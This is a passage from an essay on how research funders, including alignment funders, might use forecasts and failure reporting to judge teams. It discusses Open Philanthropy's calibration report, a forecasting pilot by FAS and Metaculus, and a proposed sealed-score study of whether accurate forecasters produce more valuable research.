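A funder that pays teams to report their failures is paying for information and can still refuse to renew their grants, though Feyerabend might have compared this to praising a thief for admitting his thefts. The scheme is weaker because teams know that someone may read their failures when the grant comes up for renewal. A funder can reduce this worry by publishing examples, if there are any, of teams that reported serious failures and still got new money.

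### What funders have tried

Open Philanthropy has done more than most funders to check its own forecasts. Its staff attach probabilities to predictions about the grants they investigate, such as whether a grantee will reach a certain milestone. In *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), Javier Prieto reported on more than 700 predictions that had come due. The staff were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90 per cent or more. Their average Brier score was about 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. The report shows that a funder can keep such records for years and publish the results, but not that the staff who forecast best also chose the best grants.

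In public science funding, the Federation of American Scientists worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on a pilot in which experts reviewed life-science proposals by estimating how likely each project was to achieve certain results and how valuable those results would be. Separating the two questions is a good idea because reviewers who give a single mark may confuse a project that is unlikely to work with one that isn't worth doing. But the pilot was mainly a test of the procedure, and it will take years to find out whether the forecasts were right.

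The nearest example in alignment is probably Geodesic's trial of conditional markets, but its forecasts came from traders and were about publication and attention. An alignment funder trying this section's approach would instead ask applicants for predictions that follow from their programmes' hard cores, and collect outsiders' forecasts on the same questions.

There is little evidence that people who forecast accurately do more valuable research. In DellaVigna and Pope's study of online workers, experts with more citations were no better at predicting the results. This is only a small reason to doubt a link, because citations are a poor measure of value and forecasting someone else's experiment may be a different skill from forecasting one's own. A link may well exist, since people who understand a subject should be able to predict some of it. For now, a funder who prefers accurate teams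 is assuming that it does.

Funders could test the assumption by collecting forecasts from every team they support and sealing the scores so that they couldn't affect any grants. After five or ten years, researchers who hadn't seen the scores would rate the value of each team's work. The test would need about 85 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between scores and ratings, so several funders would probably have to take part.
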